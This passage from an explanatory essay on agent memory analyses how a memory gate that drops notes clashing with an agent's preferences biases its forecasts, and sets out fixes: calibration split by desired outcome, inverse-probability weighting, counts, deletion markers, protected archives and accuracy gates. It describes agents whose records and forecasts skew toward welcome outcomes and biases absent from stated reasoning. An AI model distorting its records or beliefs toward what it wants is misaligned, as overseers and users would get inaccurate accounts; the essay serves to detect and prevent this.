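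Asking a copy whether its profile influenced its forecast can't replace this comparison. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for biases that affect a model's answers but don't appear in its stated reasoning. An agent with a biased gate may have nothing to report, because the profile had its effect weeks earlier, when the gate dropped the notes.

### Forecasts of welcome and unwelcome outcomes

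The third test needs no access to the gate, so the shop could run it on an agent already in use. Before each deployment, a program records the agent's forecast and which outcome its profile favours. It later compares the forecasts with the results.

Suppose the agent wants its favourite tool to succeed and a rival tool to fail. Each tool succeeds on 75 of 100 runs, but the agent forecasts 85 percent for the favourite and 65 percent for the rival. Its average forecast is 75 percent, which matches the actual success rate, so checking all 200 forecasts together would show no error. Sorting them by which outcome the agent wanted reveals the bias. The agent gave the favourite's success 85 percent instead of 75, and the rival's failure 35 percent instead of 25, so it overestimated both outcomes it wanted by ten points.

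The program must not sort the forecasts by outcome, because an agent that correctly gives every run a 75 percent chance of success would then look too optimistic about the runs that failed and too pessimistic about those that succeeded.

An agent's beliefs are biased towards its wishes if it overestimates how likely the outcomes it wants are, and against them if it underestimates this. An agent that overestimates the success of every tool equally is just optimistic. A model may also overestimate whichever outcome a question names, so half of the questions should ask about success and half about failure.

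This test can't show whether the bias is in the gate or the reader. It also needs about 300 forecasts with known results to distinguish a bias of five points from chance. If the agent has stopped using the rival tool, there will be no new results to compare with its forecasts about that tool.

### Weighting the notes that survive

Once an agent knows its retention probabilities, it can correct its estimates by inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey statistics. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018) explains the idea with a person who had a 20 percent chance of entering a sample. That person counts as five people, standing in for four similar ones who were left out. For a memory file,

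estimated number of events = sum of 1/π over the surviving notes,

where π is the retention probability of each note. For the supplier, this is the correction worked out earlier: 63/0.9 = 70 successes and 9/0.3 = 30 failures.

This estimate is right on average, but it is much noisier than a full record. If the gate keeps or drops each note independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − π)/π over all the original events, a formula that also appears in *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016). For 30 failures kept with probability 0.3,

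variance = 30 × 0.7/0.3 = 70, and standard error = √70 ≈ 8.4.

The agent's estimate could therefore easily fall anywhere from about 22 to 38 failures. If six notes had survived instead of nine, the estimate would have been 20. The estimate for successes has a standard error of only 2.8, because the gate keeps most of those notes. If the agent also knows that it placed exactly 100 orders, it can get a better estimate of failures by subtracting the estimated 70 successes from 100, which gives 30 with the same standard error of 2.8.

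The noise grows quickly as retention falls. If the gate kept only 3 percent of failures, the estimate of 30 would have a standard error of about 31. Analysts often limit such noise by capping the largest weights, but this can bring back the bias. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of hospital tests, weighting raised one estimated rate of positive results from 8.01 to 11.06 percent, and capping the weights lowered it to 8.61 percent. Before capping, the 4,608 weighted cases carried as much information as 1,363 equally weighted ones.

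The method fails completely when some events have zero probability of being retained. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) states that every unit must have a probability above zero for the estimate to be unbiased. If the gate drops every failure, the agent has no failure notes to weight, and its 63 notes of successes would look the same whether the supplier had failed 30 times or 300. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that such gaps can make the quantity an analyst wants unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't determine it.

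Unknown probabilities cause the same problem, because the supplier's surviving notes fit several failure rates equally well. The random sample described above can supply the missing probabilities.

A designer can make later repair easier by giving every note at least a small chance of being kept, perhaps one in ten, and storing that chance with the note. A gate with a fixed threshold always drops notes that score too low. A designer can still use its average retention rates to correct a count of failures, but not a description of them. If the gate kept nine short delays out of 30 and dropped the longest ones, weighting would recover the total of 30 but treat every delay as short.

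### Counts, markers and archives

A running count avoids most of this trouble. Each time an order arrives or fails to arrive, a program adds one to the right total before the gate runs. The gate can then drop any note, and the agent will still have a record that 30 of 100 orders failed. The program should keep separate totals for standard and custom orders so that the agent can treat them differently.

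Counts also stay the same when the interpretation of events changes. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that looked for an apple and a potato in a simulated house and ran out of moves. After it had found such objects in later tasks, its rewritten memory attributed the early failures to the number of moves that searching took. That explanation may well be right, but a count of failed searches would let a later reader check how often they happened. However, someone has to choose what to count in advance, so a total of late orders can't show whether they were late because of snow.

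Deletion markers are a more general protection. When the gate drops a note, a program leaves a line such as "delivery note removed, poor match with profile". Fu and colleagues found that a placeholder at each gap improved the detection of missing lines by 35.7 percent on average. But knowing that notes are missing won't correct the agent's forecast if the agent assumes that the missing orders went like the rest. Including the reason for the removal lets the agent see that this assumption is unsafe. To save space, the program can combine markers into a line such as "28 delivery notes removed in May under the profile rule".

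An archive offers the most protection, because it preserves the notes themselves. The design in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* moves notes that score below the gate's threshold into cold storage, from which the system can later restore them. This also leaves a record of what the gate rejected. The shop's agent could use such an archive to answer questions that nobody had anticipated, including the one about snow.

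The archive should hold original records, and the model that rewrites the agent's memory should have no permission to change them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) shows how much damage rewriting can do. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a test. It then updated a file of lessons after each puzzle, using the correct solutions. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 percent of the same puzzles using that file. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, its score didn't fall. In other tests, agents that kept the original episodes did about as well as those that wrote lessons. WikiTrace's links from lessons to logs serve a purpose similar to the archive's.

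With a protected archive, the designer can apply value criteria when the agent retrieves notes or chooses an action. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) gives the logical reason for filtering after storage, which is that a retrieval filter can hide stored facts but can't reconstruct facts that were never stored. A bad retrieval filter can still distort the current forecast, but someone can switch it off and ask again. To estimate how often something happens, the agent should use the counts or a fair sample of the archive, and let its values affect only what it does with the answer.

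There is a case for filtering some material before retrieval. In one test in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, misleading items outnumbered correct ones by eight to one. A system that filtered at retrieval answered no questions correctly, while one with a write gate, which filters items as they arrive, answered every question correctly. The gate filtered items by the reliability of their sources, not by whether the news was welcome, and kept the rejected items in an archive. The result supports keeping unreliable material out of ordinary searches, but gives no reason to delete it or to filter by values.

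When a customer asks the shop to erase their data, the shop has to erase it from the archive too.

### Gates that test accuracy

Some designers try to protect an agent's beliefs by testing whether each note is true. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that few systems validate a record in a separate step before relying on it. *ConsistencyGate* adds such a step. It asks a language model five times to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports a proposed fact, and admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

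In the tests, half of the proposed facts were false, so a system that stored everything had a contamination rate of 50 percent. With the gate, the rate fell to 1.2 percent on short, artificial texts, but only to 34.1 and 36.7 percent on two sets of real conversations with planted errors. Two stronger checking models lowered the 34.1 percent rate to about 19 percent.

The gate also rejected 42 percent of the correct facts in the first set of conversations, often because people had stated them indirectly. In the second set, where the facts were more explicit, it rejected only 7 percent. Other accuracy gates admit too many unsupported memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested several checks on 391 memories. With the model Qwen, the checks kept about 90 percent of the valid memories, but even the strictest admitted 77 percent of the unsupported ones.

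An accuracy gate can exclude every false note and still leave a biased sample, like the store that kept only the deployment tool's successes. Suppose 30 of a supplier's 100 deliveries fail, and the supplier confirms each success explicitly but the agent has to infer each failure from several messages. If the gate admits 93 percent of explicit facts and 58 percent of indirect ones, as ConsistencyGate did in its two tests, the store will hold about 65 successes and 17 failures. From these notes, the agent would estimate a failure rate of 21 percent instead of 30, and it could discover the error only by checking an outside record.

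Checking new facts against old memories could also lead an agent to reject true facts when the old memories are wrong. In the tests on real conversations, ConsistencyGate looked for support in the agent's existing memory, to which the researchers had already added the correct facts. No one does this for a working agent. If its memory contains the false summary "this supplier always delivers on time", such a gate might reject an accurate note about a late delivery because the two conflict.

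*MemTX* (2026) handles some conflicts more cautiously. It keeps differing records if they apply to different times, so a record of a late delivery on Wednesday needn't replace one of a punctual delivery on Tuesday. When two equally trusted sources disagree about the same time, it sets the new record aside for the user to review.
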